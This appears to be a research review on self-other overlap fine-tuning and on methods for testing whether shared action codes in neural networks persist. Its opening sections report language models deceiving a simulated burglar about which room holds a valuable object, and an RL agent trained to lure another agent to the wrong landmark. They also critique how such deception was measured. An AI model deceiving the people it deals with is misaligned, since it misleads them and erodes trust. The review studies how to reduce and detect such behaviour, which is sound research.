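The test prompt tells a language model that it wants to steal an expensive object and that a burglar named Bob wants the same object. Bob asks which room the object is in, and the model's answer counts as deception if it names the room with a cheap object instead. The researchers trained the model on pairs of prompts. In one, the model plans a theft and recommends a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans the theft and the model recommends a room to him. They applied the loss at one attention layer, and the training prompts did not include the right answer.

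| Model | Deceptive answers before | When told to be honest | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The figures after fine-tuning are averages over five training runs. The workshop abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that Mistral's deception rate fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, so the starting rate evidently varied between versions of the experiment. Scores on a general test of ability stayed about the same for Mistral and fell slightly for the larger models. In two new scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room, the larger models deceived less than 7% of the time after fine-tuning, but Mistral still deceived 99.7% of the time in the treasure hunt and 59.2% in the escape room.

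These are large changes in behaviour, but the models may not have become honest in general. A model whose goal is to get the expensive object would choose the room containing that object for itself. If fine-tuning makes advising Bob more like advising itself, it will send Bob there too, which is also the truthful answer. In the main scenario and its seven variations, Bob's target is always the same object as the model's. A better test would have Bob ask for the cheap object. An honest model would name the room with the cheap object, but a model that treated Bob as itself might still name the other room.

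The prompt also gives the model its motive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that misleading answers are not enough to show that a model has a deceptive objective. Researchers must also show that the prospect of misleading someone helped cause the answers and that the objective is the model's own. By the same reasoning, fewer misleading answers do not show that fine-tuning removed such an objective.

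*Reinforcement learning.* In a simulated game, a blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent does not, so red tends to follow blue. Carauleanu and colleagues first trained a blue agent with a reward for luring red to the wrong landmark. They then fine-tuned it for 10,000 episodes with the overlap loss while keeping that reward. Afterwards it behaved more like an honest agent trained without the reward. They could also tell the original deceptive and honest agents apart by their average overlap, with 94% accuracy using 100 to 500 episodes and 100% using 500 or more.

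However, "self" and "other" have an unusual meaning in this experiment. $A_{self}$ is blue's activity when red is out of view, and $A_{other}$ is blue's activity when the researchers edit the same observation to put red in view. In a simplified hidden unit, $h = ag + br$, where $g$ is the goal's position and $r$ is red's position (set to zero when red is out of view), the two conditions differ by $br$. The loss is therefore lowest when $b = 0$, so that red's position has no effect on the unit.

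An agent that ignores red can't lure it anywhere, so the fine-tuning may have reduced deception by weakening blue's partner representation, which would leave nothing to match. This would also explain why overlap distinguished the original agents, since the deceptive agent had to respond to red and the honest one didn't. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring overlap in an agent rewarded for guiding red to the goal. If its overlap were low, the measure would be detecting attention to red rather than deception.

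Kuhn and colleagues later called self-other overlap "primarily intuition-driven" and noted that it depends on correctly identifying which activity represents self and other. They were criticizing the method's basis and did not repeat the experiments. Correct identification matters for the blue agent because the activity labelled "other" was just its activity when another agent was visible.

### From overlap to good behaviour

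A shared code might make an agent care about others. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge (2023) argues that an agent with a learned reward model will tend to assign similar value to situations with similar codes. If its code for someone else's pain is close to its code for its own, it may treat both as bad. Fully separate codes would be inefficient because the agent would have to learn every concept twice.

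In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes (2024) accepts that the concepts overlap but argues that the shared motivation won't last. Someone who likes tofu may expect to like feta because it looks similar, but one bite will correct the mistake. In the same way, an agent will learn that another agent's meal doesn't feed it.

A network with two units can show both effects. Unit 1 is active whenever anyone eats soup, and unit 2 is active only when A does. A earns a reward of 10 for eating soup and predicts reward from a weighted sum of the two units.

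| What A has learned from | Weight on unit 1 | Weight on unit 2 | Predicted reward when B eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own meals | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both, and B's meals bring A nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Both, and B's meals cost A 10 | −10 | 20 | −10 |

The first row, which assumes that gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, shows the spillover that Millidge describes. The second shows the correction that Byrnes expects. In the third row, A wants B to go hungry. The codes for the two meals are the same in every row, so we could not tell from their overlap whether A was indifferent to B or competing with it.

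Real agents also use shared machinery for different purposes. Raileanu and colleagues' agents used their own policies to help partners in one game and beat opponents in another. Wyrick linked the same mirror candidates to both leaping away and helping. Millidge grants that an agent can simulate another's mind perfectly and use the simulation to exploit the other. To deceive B, A needs to predict what B will do with false information, and a matched code may make that prediction easier.

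If we remove unit 2 from the example, A has to predict the same reward whoever eats. This prevents the correction, but A can no longer tell whether it or B has eaten. If B asks for soup, A might serve the soup to itself. Complete overlap would therefore make A less useful to B, even if A valued both meals equally.

Carauleanu and colleagues recognise this risk. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, they added a second loss term that penalised the agent for moving differently from the original agent when both received the same observation. With the language models, they trained on a single layer and a narrow set of prompts, and they expect larger experiments to need a similar second term. They also argue that pressure to perform well will make a model less likely to lose distinctions it needs.

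As evidence, the researchers gave the language models a scenario in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and asked where Bob thinks it is. After fine-tuning, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time. The models clearly kept at least some of the distinction between themselves and Bob. But the training prompts were about theft and advice, so the researchers should also check whether the models confuse their own aims with Bob's in prompts of that kind.

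Byrnes's argument also allows for a mechanism that keeps correcting the agent back towards shared motivation. An overlap loss could play this role during training, and in the game it reduced deception even while deception was still rewarded. This doesn't show that the loss gave blue any concern for red, because weakening blue's response to red would have had the same effect.

### Keeping a measure out of training

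Before training, high overlap may be a useful sign that a network has a shared code. Once the network trains to increase overlap, it may find other ways to do so, and a high score no longer distinguishes a shared code from those alternatives. Five invented networks show the problem. For each, the table gives the overlap loss, averaged over lifting and chopping, and the cross-decoding accuracy from A's actions to B's:

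| Network | A lifts | A chops | B lifts | B chops | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate codes | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 4 | 50% |
| Separate codes, scaled down | (0.2, 0) | (−0.2, 0) | (0, 0.2) | (0, −0.2) | 0.04 | 50% |
| No action codes | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 50% |
| Identical codes | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 0 | 100% |
| Matching codes that also show who acts | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | (2, −1) | (−2, −1) | 2 | 100% |

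The loss is the same whether the codes are identical or absent. It is also lower for the scaled-down separate codes than for the network in the last row, which has a matching code and keeps track of who is acting. Zhu and colleagues' loss avoids some of these problems, because cosine similarity ignores scale and the loss pushes the codes for different actions apart. But a low value after training is still only evidence that the training worked as intended. The same applies to *UniT* (2026), which trains a shared set of codes for human and humanoid movement and presents t-SNE plots of the resulting features as evidence of alignment.

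A held-out measure is one that played no part in training or in choosing which network to keep. Carauleanu and colleagues came close to having one. They applied their loss to an attention layer but also measured overlap in the models' MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. The difference between self and other in those layers fell by 27% in Mistral and 47% in CalmeRys. It did not change in Gemma, even though Gemma's deceptive answers fell from 100% to 9.4%, so Gemma's honesty in this test did not depend on greater average overlap across its MLP layers. The researchers then measured Gemma's attention layers, where the difference fell from 11 to 7.67. That is weaker evidence, because those layers include the one they had trained and they chose this measure after the MLP measure had shown no change.

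In the kitchen, a researcher could apply an alignment loss to lifting and chopping, then cross-decode washing and serving with a partner that was not in A's alignment training. As with the earlier predictions, the researcher should specify this test before training starts and not use it to choose a checkpoint.

Comparison networks are needed to show that any benefit comes from matching. For the kitchen, one set of networks could train with the pairs swapped, so that the representation of seeing lifting aligns with the representation of doing chopping. For the language models, the researchers could align prompts about Bob with prompts about another burglar, Oliver, with neither set referring to the model. If this reduced deception just as much, overlap between self and other would not explain the reduction.

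Honesty also needs a held-out test, and an automatic lie detector may be a poor choice. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors trained on models' lies barely outperformed simple prompted ones on unfamiliar kinds of cases. It is safer to use scenarios where the researcher knows the true answer and can change what each character wants, as when Bob asks for the cheap object.

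## Checking whether matching survives a change of training, partner or environment

Even a well-designed held-out test shows only that a network had a matching code when it was tested. Developers keep training their networks, and agents meet new partners and environments. If cross-decoding later fails, the match may be gone, but the failure could have other causes. Cross-decoding may also keep working after the network has stopped using the code.

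### Lost, moved or unused

Suppose agent A had a matching code for lifting, chopping, washing and serving, and then its training, partner or environment changed. If A has *lost* the match, its activity when it watches agent B lift no longer resembles its activity when A itself lifts, although A may still represent both in separate codes. If the code has *moved*, A still uses one code for doing and seeing, but in other units or along another direction of activity. If the code is *unused*, it hasn't changed, but A now relies on something else to respond to B.

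Three tests distinguish these outcomes. The first uses a *frozen probe*, which the researcher fits to A's own actions before the change and then applies, with the same weights, to activity recorded after the change while A watches B. The second uses a *refitted probe*, which the researcher fits to A's own actions after the change and tests on the same recordings. The third is an ablation, in which the researcher removes the directions that the refitted probe uses, only while A watches B, and checks whether A still responds correctly to what B did.

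The accuracies below are invented. Guessing would give 25%, and A responds correctly 95% of the time when nothing is removed.

| State of the code | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | A's correct responses after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept and used | 84% | 85% | 30% |
| Lost | 26% | 25% | 94% |
| Moved | 27% | 84% | 31% |
| Kept but unused | 83% | 85% | 94% |

The frozen probe alone cannot distinguish a lost code from a moved one, and even both probes together would miss disuse. A code can also both move and fall out of use, which would give 27%, 84% and 94%. A refitted probe that scores far below 25% again indicates counter-matching.

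As in ordinary cross-decoding, the researcher should subtract each condition's average, recomputing the averages after the change but keeping the frozen probe's weights. Testing the frozen probe on A's own actions also helps, because if it fails there too, A's code for its own actions has changed.

When the refitted probe fails, another probe trained and tested only on B's actions shows whether A still represents those actions at all. For example, in a new kitchen with a wall between the agents, A might lose the match simply because it can't see B.

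The ablation is informative only on a task where B's action matters to A. If A's new partner always does the same thing, A doesn't need to watch it, and removing the code will have no effect even if A would use it with a less predictable partner. Every version of A should therefore be run on the same test task, such as the one with the coloured lights, with its weights frozen.

### Why similarity scores can mislead

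Calculating how similar A's hidden states are before and after the change does not replace the probes. A common similarity score, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of recordings in one network with those between the same pairs in another. It ranges from 0 to 1 and does not change when the activity is rotated or its overall scale changes.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that two networks can encode exactly the same things and still get a low score. Superposition means that a network encodes more features than it has units, by giving each feature a direction of activity and letting the directions overlap. If $z$ lists the strengths of $n$ features and $y$ the activity of $m$ units, then

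$$y = Az, \qquad m < n$$

When only a few features are active at a time, a suitable decoder can still recover them all. But the similarity score depends on $A^{\top}A$, which records how much the features' directions overlap, and two networks can pack the same features in different ways. If both choose their directions at random, the expected score is roughly

$$\frac{m}{m+n}$$

With 100 units and 1,000 features, the score is about 0.09, even though the networks share every feature. In simulations, Liu and colleagues also found that some pairs of networks sharing only some features scored higher than pairs with identical features, because the pairs with identical features had packed them into fewer units.

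The formula describes separate networks whose features are arranged in unrelated ways. A retrained network starts from its old arrangement, so its score should usually fall less than the formula predicts. A fall could still mean that the network has rearranged its features without losing any.

High scores can also mislead. Suppose A's activity varies equally along ten directions that reflect where things are in the kitchen, and one-fifth as much along an eleventh that carries the action code. If retraining deletes the eleventh direction and leaves the others unchanged, linear CKA between the old and new versions is still 0.998.

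Cross-decoding within each version avoids the main problem, because A's own actions and B's are represented with the same arrangement of features. If a "lifting" feature is active both when A lifts and when B lifts, it adds the same direction in each case. The researcher should therefore measure matching separately in each version and compare the results.

Superposition can still lower a probe's accuracy, because other active features overlap with the one it reads. Liu and colleagues recommend using a sparse autoencoder to compare features instead of units. A sparse autoencoder re-describes a network's activity as a longer list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. In most of their comparisons between two image models, DINO and CLIP, one model's features predicted the other model's activity better than the first model's raw activity did. However, two autoencoders trained on the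 same data can learn different features. Liu and colleagues trained the image models' autoencoders jointly so that both models shared one list, and comparing A before and after a change would require the same.

### Further training on the same task

Matching can change even when the task, partner and environment stay the same. Wyrick plotted the mirror neuron index for the Frog and Toad networks during training. The index rose sharply at about the time validation loss first fell below 0.06, then declined steadily while the loss continued to improve. The network with two layers of 17 units fits this pattern. After 70 epochs (passes through the training data), its loss had fallen to 0.044 and its index was 0.0054, less than half that of the five published high-index checkpoints. This is weak confirmation, because the network also differs from those checkpoints in size.

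Wyrick proposes that sharing is greatest when a network has just become competent and has to stay flexible. On this view the decline is a real loss of sharing, which is plausible because the two characters' distress usually calls for different actions. A network that keeps improving could therefore benefit from separating the codes.

But the index could also fall even if the hidden units didn't change, because it includes the four outputs. Suppose that, early in training, distress in either character raises the probability of helping by 0.2. In a network with two layers of 11 units, that output alone would add 0.2/26, or about 0.0077, to the index. This is more than 60% of the highest value Wyrick lists. The contribution would disappear once the network learned to help only when Toad was in distress.

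A change in the hidden units' arbitrary scale could have a similar effect. The code might also have moved to units that become less active when either character is in distress, and the index does not count those units as shared.

Wyrick saved the weights after every epoch, so a researcher could test these explanations without training new networks. The researcher would take the peak and final checkpoints of one run, leave out the outputs, and standardise the hidden units' activity. At each checkpoint, they would train a new probe to detect Frog's distress and test it on Toad's. If the probe did much worse at the final checkpoint, the network would have lost some of its shared code. If it did equally well, the index would have fallen because of the outputs, the scale of the activity, or a move of the shared code within the hidden units.

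The shared input code for distress makes a high score at either checkpoint hard to interpret, but it stayed the same throughout training, so it can't explain the decline. Because matching can decline during training, a researcher who tests only the lowest-loss checkpoint may miss an earlier match, and one who tests only an early checkpoint may report a match that the finished network no longer has.

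### Training on opposite responses

The clearest evidence that a change in training can reverse a match comes from a study of people. In *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*, Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007) applied magnetic pulses over the motor cortex to make hand muscles twitch. If watching a movement partly activates the muscle that would perform it, a pulse should produce a larger twitch in that muscle. The researchers recorded from the two muscles that move the index finger and the little finger sideways. Before training, each muscle twitched more when participants watched the finger it controls move.

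Sixteen people then did 864 training trials. Half moved the same finger as the hand on the screen. The other half moved the index finger when they saw the little finger move, and the reverse. This was harder at first, but that group's average response time fell from 493 milliseconds in the first block to 415 in the last. The researchers repeated the measurement 24 hours later, while participants watched and kept their hands still. In the group trained on opposite responses, the effect had reversed, so each muscle now twitched more at the sight of the other finger. The effect had not changed in the group trained on matching responses.

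Both groups saw each movement equally often and made each movement equally often. They differed only in which observed movement was paired with which performed movement, so the pairing must have caused the reversal. The researchers had picked the 16 participants who showed the clearest mirror effect from a group of 44. People chosen for an extreme result tend to score less extremely when retested, but this would have weakened the effect in both groups rather than reversing it in one.

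In *Through the looking glass*, a later brain-imaging experiment, Catmur, Gillmeister and colleagues trained one group of people to make matching responses to hand and foot movements and another group to make opposite responses. The brain areas that responded more to the sight of hands in the first group responded more to the sight of feet in the second. Each brain area contains many cells, so this result does not show whether the same cells changed their responses or different cells took over.

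Another possibility is that participants were still following the rule they had learned, such as "if index, move little". Cavallo, Heyes and colleagues (2013), in *Timecourse of mirror and counter-mirror effects measured with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, looked for signs of this in when the training effect appeared. Retrieving a rule should take longer than responding through a direct link between sight and movement, and Barchiesi and Cattaneo had found no effect of such training until 320 milliseconds after the movement began. Cavallo and colleagues first found that the ordinary mirror effect appears at about 200 milliseconds. Before that, both muscles responded more to the index finger, which is a general response rather than a match. They then trained 18 new people on opposite responses and found that training had changed the effect at 200, 250 and 320 milliseconds.

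This makes a slow rule less likely. The size of the training effect did not differ significantly between the three time points, but 18 people could have been too few to detect a modest difference. The experiment had no group trained on matching responses, so the comparison between pairings still depends on the earlier studies.

An artificial agent retrained on opposite responses might therefore acquire a counter-matching instead of merely losing its match. The small linear network suggests how. In this original illustration, lifting is +1 and chopping is −1, and A has one hidden unit. Order cards reach the unit through a weight $a$, the sight of B's action reaches it through $b$, and the unit drives the output through $w$. A begins with the smallest weights that let it follow cards and copy B. The researcher then retrains it only on the sight of B, with the responses swapped, so $wb$ has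 to change from 1 to −1. With small steps and no weight decay, gradient descent keeps $b^2 - w^2$ constant, and this determines the path:

| Stage of retraining | $a$ | $b$ | $w$ | Response to card, $wa$ | Response to sight, $wb$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1 | 1 |
| When $b$ reaches zero | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0 |
| End | 0.84 | −0.84 | 1.19 | 1 | −1 |

A's code for the cards never changes. Its response to them weakens and then recovers, even though retraining includes no cards. Cross-decoding from cards to sights would go from perfect accuracy to chance, and then to being wrong every time. A researcher who tested A only at the middle stage would conclude that A had lost its code for B's actions, when A was partway through reversing that code.

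A larger network could also learn the new responses in other units, leaving the old link in place but outweighed by them. To check for this, the researcher could remove the directions A acquired during retraining and see whether A starts copying B again.

The human experiments also suggest how to run the test. Like the human group trained on matching responses, some copies of A should keep practising copying for as many steps as the others practise opposite responses. The researcher should record A while it watches B without responding. Recording for several steps after B acts would show whether the reversed code appears as soon as A sees the action or only later, when A might have applied a rule.

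### A different partner

A new partner changes A's inputs but not its weights. If the frozen probe then fails on A, the failure would mean that A's code was specific to the old partner. A has not forgotten anything, so bringing back the old partner should restore the old result.

The best evidence on this comes from mice. Zhang and colleagues identified the same neurons in recordings of a mouse with two different partners, and compared how much each neuron contributed to the dimensions the mouse shared with each partner. The contributions of GABAergic neurons were consistently more similar across partners than in time-shuffled data, and more similar than those of glutamatergic neurons. The researchers also report that the shared dimensions and the unique dimensions (those specific to one animal's activity) differed in stability across partners.

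This shows that the shared dynamics are stable, but three features of the comparison limit what it implies about matching. It includes only neurons found in both recordings, so it may leave out cells that were active with just one partner. The similarity could also come from the mouse's own behaviour, because a mouse that fights both partners will have similar activity with both. Finally, the comparison uses the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between two sets of weights, so a direction and its exact opposite count as identical. That is reasonable for shared dimensions, whose sign is arbitrary, but a test of matching needs the sign to distinguish matching from counter-matching.

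Taking absolute values also makes unrelated directions score above zero. The average score for two random directions is about 0.08 with 100 units and about 0.64 with two. A similarity score across partners therefore needs to be reported alongside the score for shuffled data, as it was for the mice.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their artificial chasers with a partner that moved at random. Chasers trained with rewards for contact still collided with this partner more often, and kept it in view for longer, than chasers trained without those rewards. Their skill carried over to an unfamiliar partner, but this result concerns behaviour, not representations. The researchers couldn't have measured shared dimensions with the random partner, because it had no network to compare, though a probe on the chaser's own activity would still work.

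An agent's ability to adjust to a new partner, as the Overcooked agent did when its partner's speeds reversed, also does not show that its action code is stable. The agent's code for lifting should stay the same even though its estimate of the partner's speed should change. To test this, the researcher can fit a probe to A's own actions and apply it to several partners that A never met in training, including some that move differently. The researcher then subtracts the averages for each partner separately.

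### A different environment, with or without fine-tuning

Moving A to a new kitchen and fine-tuning it there are two separate changes that often happen together. Testing both versions of A in both kitchens separates them:

| | Original kitchen | New kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | The baseline | Whether the old code works with new inputs |
| After fine-tuning | Whether fine-tuning damaged the old code | Whether fine-tuning kept or built a match here |

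If, before fine-tuning, A fails only in the new kitchen, the code depends on features of the old one, perhaps on where the stove was. If A fails in the original kitchen only after fine-tuning, the new training overwrote the code. A developer who tested only the fine-tuned agent in its new kitchen could not tell these two causes apart.

Experiments on partner information cover parts of this table but did not test action matching. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained separate networks for each kitchen layout, so their results don't show whether one network's code would persist in a different layout. When Carauleanu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral for self-other overlap, its honesty in the original scenario did not carry over to the treasure hunt. The deception rate alone can't show whether the extra overlap was missing in the treasure hunt or was present but didn't affect the answers.

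A new environment can also change what an action involves. If the new kitchen has a lever that raises the pot, B might lift the pot by pulling the lever and A by using both hands, so the two actions could match only in their effect. The test should therefore include some actions that look the same in both kitchens.

### A retest schedule

Researchers have to fit a probe and save it, along with the recordings, before the change. Otherwise, they can only fit a new probe to new recordings.

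| Stage | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before the change | Save the weights, the optimiser's state, the probes and the averages they subtract, the directions to ablate, a fixed set of observations, the partners' policies and the random seeds |
| Start of the change | Make two copies of each of ten networks; change one copy, and give its twin the same amount of training or play under the old conditions |
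| During the change | Test both copies at checkpoints chosen in advance, including some near the middle |
| After the change | Freeze the weights, replay the saved observations, then run new episodes; apply the frozen probe, the refitted probe and the ablation |
| Comparisons | Shuffled labels, untrained networks, probes on the raw input, and removal of other directions with as much variance and as much influence on the outputs |

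Replaying the saved observations gives both copies the same input, so any difference in their activity comes from their weights. New episodes are still needed to show how A now behaves. The rules for discarding episodes should stay the same. Zhang and colleagues left out episodes in which agents got stuck for more than 1% of the time. If a change makes A get stuck more often, such a rule could hide the damage, so the researcher should report how many episodes it removed.

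The twins are needed because codes drift during ordinary training, as Wyrick's index did. For each of the ten networks, the researcher compares how far refitted-probe accuracy falls in the changed copy and in its twin. If the change made no difference, either copy would be equally likely to show the larger fall, and the changed copy would do so in at least nine networks only about 1% of the time. With five networks, even a larger fall in all five changed copies would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

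A larger fall shows that the match has weakened, but not that it is gone. With four actions and 400 test recordings from separate episodes, a probe at chance would usually score between 21% and 29%. A reasonable rule is to call the match lost if the refitted probe scores within this range in at least nine of the ten changed copies, while their twins stay well above it. If accuracy falls from 85% to 55%, it has lost half of its margin over chance, and the researcher should report the match as weakened. With only 40 recordings, the range for a probe at chance would be about 12% to 38%, and a weak match could easily be mistaken for a lost one.

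Probes will still succeed on a code that A no longer uses, so disuse needs its own threshold. The researcher should call a code unused only if removing it harms A's responses no more than removing the comparison directions does, but still makes the twins fail.
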